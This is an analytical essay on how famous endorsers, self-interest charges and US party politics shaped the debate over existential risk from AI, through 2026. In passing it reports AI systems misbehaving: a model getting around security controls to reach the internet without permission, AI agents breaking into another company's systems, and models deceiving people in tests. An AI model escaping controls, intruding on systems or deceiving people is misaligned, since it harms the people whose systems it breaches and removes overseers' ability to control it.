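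Ng claimed that dangerous AI was far away and that early work on it would be wasted. Translation programs had processed nearly all the parallel text in English and Chinese, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it, so he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms. That reasoning has held up poorly. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Russell disputed the claim about wasted effort in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought AI researchers were more like people planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what anyone would breathe there.

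Other researchers were impatient with Musk in particular. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning professor at the University of Washington, sided with Mark Zuckerberg in his 2017 public argument with Musk about AI. According to *The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017), Domingos told Wired that many researchers had "tried to educate" Musk. Years before he signed the extinction statement, Bengio complained of "fear-mongering" in Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*. He feared that it would confuse the public, drive away investors and students, and perhaps provoke someone to attack AI researchers.

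The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with technology companies among its donors, mocked the warnings. ITIF (2016) gave its 2015 "Luddite Award", an annual prize for the worst anti-technology idea, to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. They won 27 per cent of a public vote against nine other nominees, but anyone could vote, so the result is weak evidence of expert opinion. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, called Musk and Hawking pioneers of science and technology and did not question their credentials. He objected that phrases like "summoning the demon" frightened policymakers and could reduce investment in AI, which has since grown enormously.

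Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show with data that researchers did not share the fear. His 2016 article, which survives as a repost in Woord's *The Era of AI*, opened by linking alarming headlines to remarks by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's book. That March, the field's main American association had asked 193 of its fellows, all researchers with long records of important work, a single question on his behalf: when would humans achieve superintelligence? According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years", and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that the experts saw no threat.

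Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that as evidence that Russell was not worried. The same figures could have supported a headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom had asked about danger in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

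Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because a catastrophe can be worth preventing even if it is decades away. People could also worry about AI without expecting the danger soon. Two people who were worried had written in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted to start safety research early because they thought it would take decades.

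Etzioni stood by his data but apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also agreed with his critics that the press had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Some of the experts' hostility was therefore a reaction to the headlines, which supports the view that fame harmed the idea. But some experts were worried about AI too. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had already answered a published list of sceptics with a list of well-known professors and industry scientists who had made strong statements about the danger, though few newspaper readers would have recognised their names.

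### Hinton and Bengio change sides

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 Hinton left Google and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* records that Bengio, who had not previously been concerned about extinction, changed his mind the same year. His reversal is more persuasive than another warning from Musk would have been, because Bengio had to contradict his own earlier complaint about fear-mongering and had no AI company to promote.

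After this, critics could no longer plausibly say that people who worried about AI did not understand it. Ng acknowledged in 2023 that prominent scientists now shared the fear. He said he felt obliged to keep an open mind, partly because he thought highly of some of them, and he began interviewing people who might change his view. He remained sceptical, but he gave Hinton and Bengio a hearing that he had not given Musk and Hawking.

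LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not change his mind, and told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks that language models understand too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He argues that engineers would choose a machine's objectives and could refine its design gradually, as they did with aircraft. Hinton doubts that engineers could keep control of something much cleverer than themselves. The two men have similar credentials, so a layperson cannot choose between them on expertise. Neither has been able to study a superintelligent machine, and knowing how to build neural networks may be a poor guide to how one would behave.

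Ng and LeCun soon questioned the companies' motives. In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were promoting fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with free, open-source models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying. Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could talk about the threat.

### The charge that fear is good for business

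The pause letter gave critics a specific target, but this suspicion was older than ChatGPT. Years earlier, The Conversation's *Will AI spell the end of humanity?* had argued that technology leaders enjoyed seeing themselves as people who could destroy humanity or make it immortal, and that researchers who spoke of an "existential threat" attracted generous funding.

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that language models string words together without understanding them, absorb prejudices from their training data and use a lot of energy. On 31 March 2023 the four publicly rejected the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed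 recommendations they supported, such as marking synthetic media. They thought talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the companies had built. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

Their reply was mostly about priorities, but Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter promoted a narrative "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut whose work the letter also cited, complained that less extreme risks did not get "Hollywood-level attention". She found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a letter about misinformation after researchers had reported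 that it had increased on Twitter under his ownership.

Musk's signature also raised suspicions about competition. spinellis.gr's *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would mainly stop OpenAI, giving its rivals six months to catch up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called this idea "hilarious" and told Reuters that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. But Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. Tegmark could be right about the letter's purpose even if Musk had a commercial reason to sign.

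Two months later, the chiefs of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement, and critics now complained that the warnings were marketing. Columbia Journalism Review reported in June 2023 that various participants in the debate saw a "credibility problem" because industry leaders seemed to be exaggerating the threat to look both powerful and responsible. Bender compared them to a Scooby-Doo villain who dresses up as a monster to distract people from his real business. She later wrote *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* for Scientific American with Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute. They argued that companies justified their warnings with "pseudoscientific research reports" and that policymakers should instead rely on scholarship about wrongful arrests, discrimination and wage theft.

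A more specific charge is regulatory capture, meaning that companies seek rules that favour them over competitors. Altman suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI could easily afford to apply for licences, but a university or a small company that gives its software away might not. David Sacks later made a similar charge against Anthropic while serving in the Trump administration. But a proposal can benefit its sponsor and still be sensible. Safety inspections, for example, are easier for large airlines to afford than for small ones. Critics therefore also need to show that the proposed rule would do little for safety.

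Some scholars still distrust the idea because of who endorses it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They blame influential figures such as Musk, Altman, Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen for bringing "sensationalist and alarmist" claims into science, though they accept that acclaimed scientists give the warnings legitimacy. But their list groups opponents together, since Andreessen published an essay in 2023 dismissing the fear that AI would kill everyone. If specialists can mistake him for an ally of people who want to slow AI development, the presence of so many famous technologists in the debate has probably made it harder to see who believes what.

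### Testing the self-interest argument

The argument behind these charges has three steps:

1. AI companies gain when people fear that AI could cause extinction.
2. Their executives warn of extinction because the companies gain.
3. The executives' warnings are therefore unreliable.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list ways AI companies could gain from talk of extinction. It can advertise their products, burden competitors with rules, attract investment, make jobs at the companies seem important, and turn regulators' attention from copyright and privacy to hypothetical machines. They add that academics who talk about existential risk in good faith may be helping the companies unintentionally.

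Yet most large technology companies have acted as if talk of AI's dangers would hurt them. In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely reviewed public statements by the heads of the most valuable technology companies and found that only Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon, and Zuckerberg had described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, and its value had risen eightfold in two years without frightening talk from him. Lovely also recounts a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg wanted Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would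 harm the world.

Lovely's survey does not fully answer the critics, who mainly accuse OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A young laboratory that needs money and scientists may gain from sounding dangerous, while an established company that sells advertising or office software loses. But Altman became less alarming as OpenAI grew. In February 2015 he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but his long essay of September 2024 did not mention extinction. Lovely thinks that by then the laboratories no longer needed such fears to attract investors, if they ever had, and worried more about regulation. So the first step of the argument holds only for some companies at some times.

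The second step concerns motives, which outsiders cannot observe directly. Kayser-Bril contrasts AI companies with cigarette makers, who responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and with the nuclear industry, which has always played down the danger of accidents. He thinks AI executives saw how powerful stories of extinction were and used them, but he cites no document in which they say so. The contrast also weakens his argument, because if telling the public that a product might kill everyone were good for business, some earlier industry would probably have tried it.

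The timing also suggests that the executives believed what they said. Musk and Altman gave their warnings before OpenAI existed, and an employee of a leading lab told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine in private. But that employee is a single anonymous source, and a person can both believe a warning and profit from it. Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably destroy the world, but that "great companies" would come first.

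Even if both premises were true, they would show only that the warnings are weak evidence, not that they are false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is serious. If executives would give the same warning whether or not the danger was serious, hearing one should leave her estimate at 10 per cent. If they were twice as likely to warn when it was serious, she should raise her estimate to about 18 per cent. A warning should lower her estimate only if executives were more likely to give one when the danger was not serious, and a profit motive alone does not imply that.

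She could also ignore the executives and listen to people with no stake, which Lovely calls a good instinct. He suggests Bengio, who never joined a big technology company. But critics point to stakes other than company profits. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* describes readers who ask why they should trust people whose careers depend on protecting them from AI. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to say who pays for each warning, and names Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried as the main funders. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, with money from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and others. Such donors do not sell AI, but a researcher who decided the danger was exaggerated might lose their support.

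### When a warning costs something

Economists can judge claims by people with a motive to mislead by looking for a costly signal, an action that is worthwhile for someone sincere but too expensive for a pretender. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, employers can treat a degree as a sign of ability, even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that able students find degrees easier to earn. Suppose being believed is worth *b* to a company, and that backing a warning with some action has a net cost of *s* to a sincere company and *p* to a pretender. The action separates them if *s* < *b* < *p*. Signing a one-sentence statement costs both almost nothing, so it doesn't separate them.

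When more than a thousand laboratory employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development, critics immediately questioned their motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported accusations of virtue signalling and regulatory capture, and complaints that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer that everyone slow down, but any laboratory that slows down alone falls behind, so they all carry on. A company that keeps racing may still be sincere about wanting to slow down, but its statements give outsiders little evidence of whether it is.

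When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work.

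Amodei called Anthropic's delay a substantial concession because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay was a far greater sacrifice than a signature. It would also be a smaller sacrifice for a sincere company than for one feigning concern, because the sincere company values the extra time for safety work. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, but only after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of sincerity because no such incident prompted it, whereas a company might stop after one just to protect itself.

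Outsiders still cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up, because nobody outside the company can check whether it would have started training in November anyway. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, 11 days after it went public, though they may have risen for other reasons. After earlier slowdowns, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of companies deciding case by case.

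The delay may also do little for safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. In a separate post of December 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, its forecasters estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That estimate covers only the benefit to the public, and Anthropic's own losses could still be large. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Amodei is sincere but that the delay will make little difference.

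AI companies might lose nothing by slowing down together. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American antitrust law forbids rivals to agree to limit what they offer, because customers then get less for their money. If the subscribers are right, companies that slowed down together would save on development without losing ground to each other, so supporting a slowdown would not involve a sacrifice that made their concern more credible.

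The allegation may be hard to prove, since similar public statements do not by themselves amount to an agreement. But it puts executives in an awkward position, because slowing down together is the obvious way out of their prisoner's dilemma. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Executives who wait for permission look insincere to critics like Giansiracusa, but making a deal without it risks another lawsuit.

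### Who gains from doubt

Sceptics can be self-interested too. LeCun worked for Meta and Ng for Baidu when they dismissed the danger, and both companies wanted freedom to develop AI. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American think tank, thought most scepticism was honest. But in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), he warned that companies could promote it to avoid regulation, as tobacco and chemical companies had promoted doubt that their products were harmful. He expected this to work well, because the future of AI is very uncertain and companies could find many sincere sceptics to quote.

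Baum expected AI companies to play down the risks of their products, as tobacco companies did, whereas Kayser-Bril accuses them of playing up the risks. Each describes part of the industry. Zuckerberg's request to Musk in 2014 fits Baum's prediction, while Kayser-Bril's main example is the laboratory chiefs who signed the extinction statement. Neither argument shows whether the claims about AI are true. LeCun, for example, may be right about AI whatever Meta gained from his opinion.

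People who accept the warnings can also treat honest doubt as a defect. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce them, at least among AI researchers. It lists "AI Risk Denialism" as a keyword. A researcher with technical objections is unlikely to feel heard by someone who uses that term.

### What AI researchers told surveys

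If famous or self-interested speakers had made experts distrust the idea, surveys of AI researchers might show less concern after the most publicised warnings. The newest survey used an open question, which avoids suggesting an answer, to ask researchers what worried them most. More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries answered, and Ananya Karanam of University College London, whose team ran the survey, says they told "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. But a researcher whose main worry is misinformation may also think there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the results do not show how many researchers reject AI risk.

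AI Impacts' surveys of researchers do not suggest that the publicity of 2023 made them much more or much less worried about AI. In October 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that bad. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

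Whatever irritation the celebrities caused did not stop researchers from wanting more work on AI safety. The share who wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research rose from about half in 2016 to 69 per cent by the summer of 2022, and was 70 per cent in October 2023. Most of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT, Hinton's departure from Google and the 2023 letters. Musk and Hawking's earlier warnings may have contributed, but so may the new research grants and the rapid improvement of language models.

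## The view that endorsers gave AI risk a party label

AI researchers answered surveys much the same way before and after the 2023 warnings, but American politicians changed their positions considerably. In October 2023 a Democratic president ordered the developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and senators of both parties were discussing licences. Three years later a Republican president called the danger a hoax, while Bernie Sanders, the best-known figure on the American left, wanted to ban superintelligence.

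One explanation is that AI risk took on the politics of the people who spoke for it, because politicians judged the warnings by the speakers' party rather than their content. If so, politicians' positions should follow the loyalties of the best-known endorsers, and opponents should treat those endorsers as political enemies. The record since 2024 fits the second prediction much better than the first.

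### Musk changes sides

Musk had no settled party when he began warning about AI. By his own account he had mostly voted for Democrats. He joined two of Trump's business councils after the 2016 election and left them in June 2017, when Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement. A month later, at a meeting of state governors from both parties, he urged them to regulate AI before something went wrong. He announced in May 2022 that he would vote Republican, but as late as March 2024 he said he would give money to neither presidential candidate.

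Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania. Musk spent more than $250 million on the election, and in early 2025 he led the administration's drive to cut federal jobs and spending. The two men fell out publicly that June and later made peace.

Musk's endorsement did not make AI risk a Republican cause, as it should have if politicians took their opinions from the most famous endorser. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, when Musk was his most prominent supporter. Musk was still worried about AI. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) lists him with Amodei and Altman among the executives who wanted more government oversight in September 2026. But during the campaign and his months in government he had spoken mostly about spending, immigration and diversity programmes,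 so Republicans who followed him heard little to suggest that AI risk was part of their party's programme.

Musk's belief in AI risk did not make Democrats drop the issue, either. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches from the November 2026 midterms in which candidates attacked data centres and the influence of technology billionaires. These Democrats seem to have seen Musk as someone who builds AI rather than someone who fears it, so their dislike of him gave them another reason to regulate AI.

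### The donors and Biden's order

The funders of AI risk work gave Republicans firmer grounds for linking the cause with Democrats. Moskovitz and Tuna, who financed Open Philanthropy, also spent tens of millions of dollars to defeat Trump in 2016 and 2020. Bankman-Fried gave more than $5 million to groups that supported Biden in 2020. Open Philanthropy also funded institutions that supplied Biden's administration with staff and ideas. Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown centre it funded, worked in Biden's White House and then became head of RAND, a research institute that advises the government. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI.

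Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of safety tests. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, saying it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology".

The platform did not specify which ideas it meant. Much of the order concerned discrimination, privacy and workers' rights, which mattered more to civil rights groups and unions than to effective altruists. Republicans were attacking diversity policies in universities and companies at the time, and may have objected to those parts and hardly noticed the rest. Bankman-Fried's politics were also less one-sided than they looked. After FTX collapsed, he said he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats, but in ways that hid his name.

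Donors who dismissed AI risk may have done as much to give it a party label as those who believed in it. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and named Biden's policies on AI and cryptocurrency among their reasons. Sacks had held a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco the month before. Trump therefore had rich supporters who wanted Biden's executive order on AI gone, whatever he thought of the effective altruists.

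### From Paris to the charge of fear-mongering

Vice President J. D. Vance explained the new policy on 11 February 2025 at the Paris summit, which followed the one at Bletchley Park. He said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also told governments to be suspicious when large, established companies asked for safety rules. In June the administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities.

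Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, directed the same suspicion at Anthropic in October 2025, after Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, published an essay about his fear of the systems the company was building. Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, his criticism centred on Anthropic's support for California's Senate Bill 53.

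That charge was about money, and one could make it against a company of any politics. But Sacks had also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported, and that charge did assign the company to a side. In a long statement, Amodei denied that his models were politically biased and expressed support for American leadership in AI. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Amodei aligned himself with Vance. Support from Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the Democrats' largest donors, probably undid some of this effort, because a Republican who followed the quarrel would have learned that a Democratic billionaire was on Anthropic's side.

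### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The quarrel grew in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI for "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Politico's *'Attempted corporate murder'* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The Pentagon then tried to label Anthropic a security risk. In June, a temporary ban by the administration forced the company to abruptly cut off access to one of its most advanced models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

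The dispute was about surveillance and weapons, which are separate subjects from AI risk, but it affected how conservatives described Amodei, who had warned of that risk. The Washington Examiner commentary *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* called him "a left-leaning fellow" and blamed his refusal on "social-justice enzymes". It also made a substantive objection, comparing Anthropic to an aircraft maker that sells the military a fighter jet with a list of things it may not bomb. Still, many readers must have learned that Amodei was on the left before they knew what he thought about superintelligence.

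Some of Trump's natural allies sided with Anthropic, or at least opposed its punishment. In Politico's *'Bitterly ironic'* (2026), technology lobbyists, investors and a former Trump adviser warned that the punishment was endangering the president's plans for AI. One critic told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that the administration was practising "very personalist regulation". If that is right, Anthropic's offence was defying Trump, and a company that feared human extinction but did as the Pentagon asked might have had no trouble.

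### September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two weeks after OpenAI disclosed this, The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and some of Trump's conservative supporters both blamed his ties to the technology industry for the government's limited response. Bannon called its regulation of AI inadequate for such a threat to national security.

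Amodei published an essay on Saturday 12 September asking for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Altman agreed with him that weekend and asked the government to help with international coordination. Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force.

Trump went much further on Monday, writing on Truth Social, his social media site, that the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". He described "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, and wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) quotes a post in which he mocked Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". He also told "Conspiracy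 Theorists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware.

Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, reports that Trump also compared AI risk to the investigation of his links with Russia, to his two impeachments, and to climate change, which he calls a hoax too. His supporters remember most of these as attacks by Democrats, and someone who had never thought about superintelligence could now see it the same way. Vance and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, backed Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

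Trump's reasoning contradicted the charge Sacks had made a year earlier, that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both men opposed Anthropic, but they could not both be right about the same rules. This is the pattern to expect when politicians judge a warning by the people who give it.

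Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said he would rename AI "super intelligence" because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. The next day, Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence in the usual sense of the word.

In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Work on the most advanced permitted systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need federal approval before releasing them. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in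 prison.

The bill would also ban systems with warning signs of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these signs as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Some existing models have deceived people in tests, so the bill, read strictly, might outlaw products already on sale. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill in their own names, but it had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

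That week, technology chief executives were urging the UN to act, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The UN was a reasonable place to seek an agreement that includes China, since that requires diplomacy. But it was a poor place to win over Republicans, because Trump had just told the same assembly that controlling AI was a globalist scheme.

Yet on 29 September Trump signed an accord with several AI executives at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia as the other signers. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that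 nobody could enforce it in court. But the accord included a line that it might make sense to write these steps into law over time, a surprising concession from a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier. Amodei, standing near him, said that the technology had "very real risks".

### Dissenters in both parties

Republicans had been divided over AI for more than a year by then. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. That September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit advanced systems to federal testing before release, partly to find out whether people might lose control of them. Glenn Beck, whose radio audience is strongly conservative, signed the superintelligence statement a month later. NOTUS reported that Trump's closeness to the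 industry had alienated some Republicans in Congress and caused a backlash among Republican state legislators.

Conservative media were also divided. The Daily Wire portrayed the warnings as hysteria that benefits only a few people, but it acknowledged that Fox News had also interviewed Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 9 September, Coxon told Fox's viewers, who trust the network, that self-improving AI could become capable of taking over the world by the end of the decade. Trump called it a hoax five days later.

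On 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, Sanders spoke in Washington at a conference on AI that Bannon also attended. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted "a more measured approach" than their ban. He had already called on Trump and Xi Jinping to reach a deal that each side could verify.

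Some Democrats have sided with the industry. Pelosi opposed California's SB 1047, and so did Zoe Lofgren, a congresswoman from Silicon Valley, who thought it focused too much on hypothetical dangers and too little on existing ones. But by the autumn of 2026, ambitious Democrats were moving towards regulation. Newsom, who had vetoed that bill, signed an order on 18 September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Four days later Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced a plan to regulate AI. Cappelletti names both among the possible presidential candidates who rushed out proposals in those weeks.

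### Party or populism?

Sanders and Bannon are both populists. They describe politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a powerful elite, in which they include the heads of AI companies. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* argued that populist anger over AI was growing faster than many in either party had expected. Populism might therefore explain support for restraining AI better than party affiliation does.

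As a rough test of this view, the table sorts twelve well-known people by party and by whether they have backed strict limits on advanced AI. A P marks those whom most observers would call populists. Sanders is formally an independent but caucuses with the Democrats in the Senate.

| | Backs strict limits | Opposes them |
|---|---|---|
| **Republican side** | Steve Bannon (P), Glenn Beck (P), Josh Hawley (P) | Donald Trump (P), J. D. Vance (P), David Sacks |
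| **Democratic side** | Bernie Sanders (P), Greg Casar (P), Susan Rice, Scott Wiener | Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren |

The guess that Democrats want limits and Republicans do not is right for seven of the twelve people. The guess that populists want limits and others do not is right for eight. Coin tosses would be right for six on average, so neither guess is much use.

Trump and Vance are counterexamples to the second guess, because they talk like populists but side with the technology companies. Calling them false populists on this subject would raise the guess's score to ten, but only by defining a populist as someone who opposes AI companies, which would make the guess true by definition.

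The choice of names also makes party look less important than it is among people with the power to make policy. Republican dissenters take up half of the top row because they are famous for dissenting, but Bannon and Beck hold no office and Hawley is one of a hundred senators, while Trump and Vance control the executive branch. Musk fits nowhere in the table, since he asks for oversight while trying to build the most powerful systems himself.

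Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sorts the participants into six groups instead, and separates "AI Populists" from the AI safety movement. In her account, the populists think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Candidates in both parties had presented AI as a fight over jobs and corporate power since early in the campaign, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A politician can win votes that way without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe, so populists on the left and right who agree to restrain AI companies are allies of the safety movement but don't necessarily share its concern about catastrophe.

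### What the election money bought

Both sides of the argument spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen, Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife helped fund Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and one federal law in place of state laws. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit arm of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each network had one branch for Democrats and another for Republicans. The donors evidently thought that neither position belonged to one party, or hoped to keep either from becoming partisan.

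The industry's side had more money but spent less on candidates. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By Gage's count, pro-industry groups spent $27.9 million for or against candidates up to 6 November, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. The two trackers probably include different groups.

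The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for the industry. Fortune (2026) concluded after 35 elections that AI companies were "getting very little in return" for their money.

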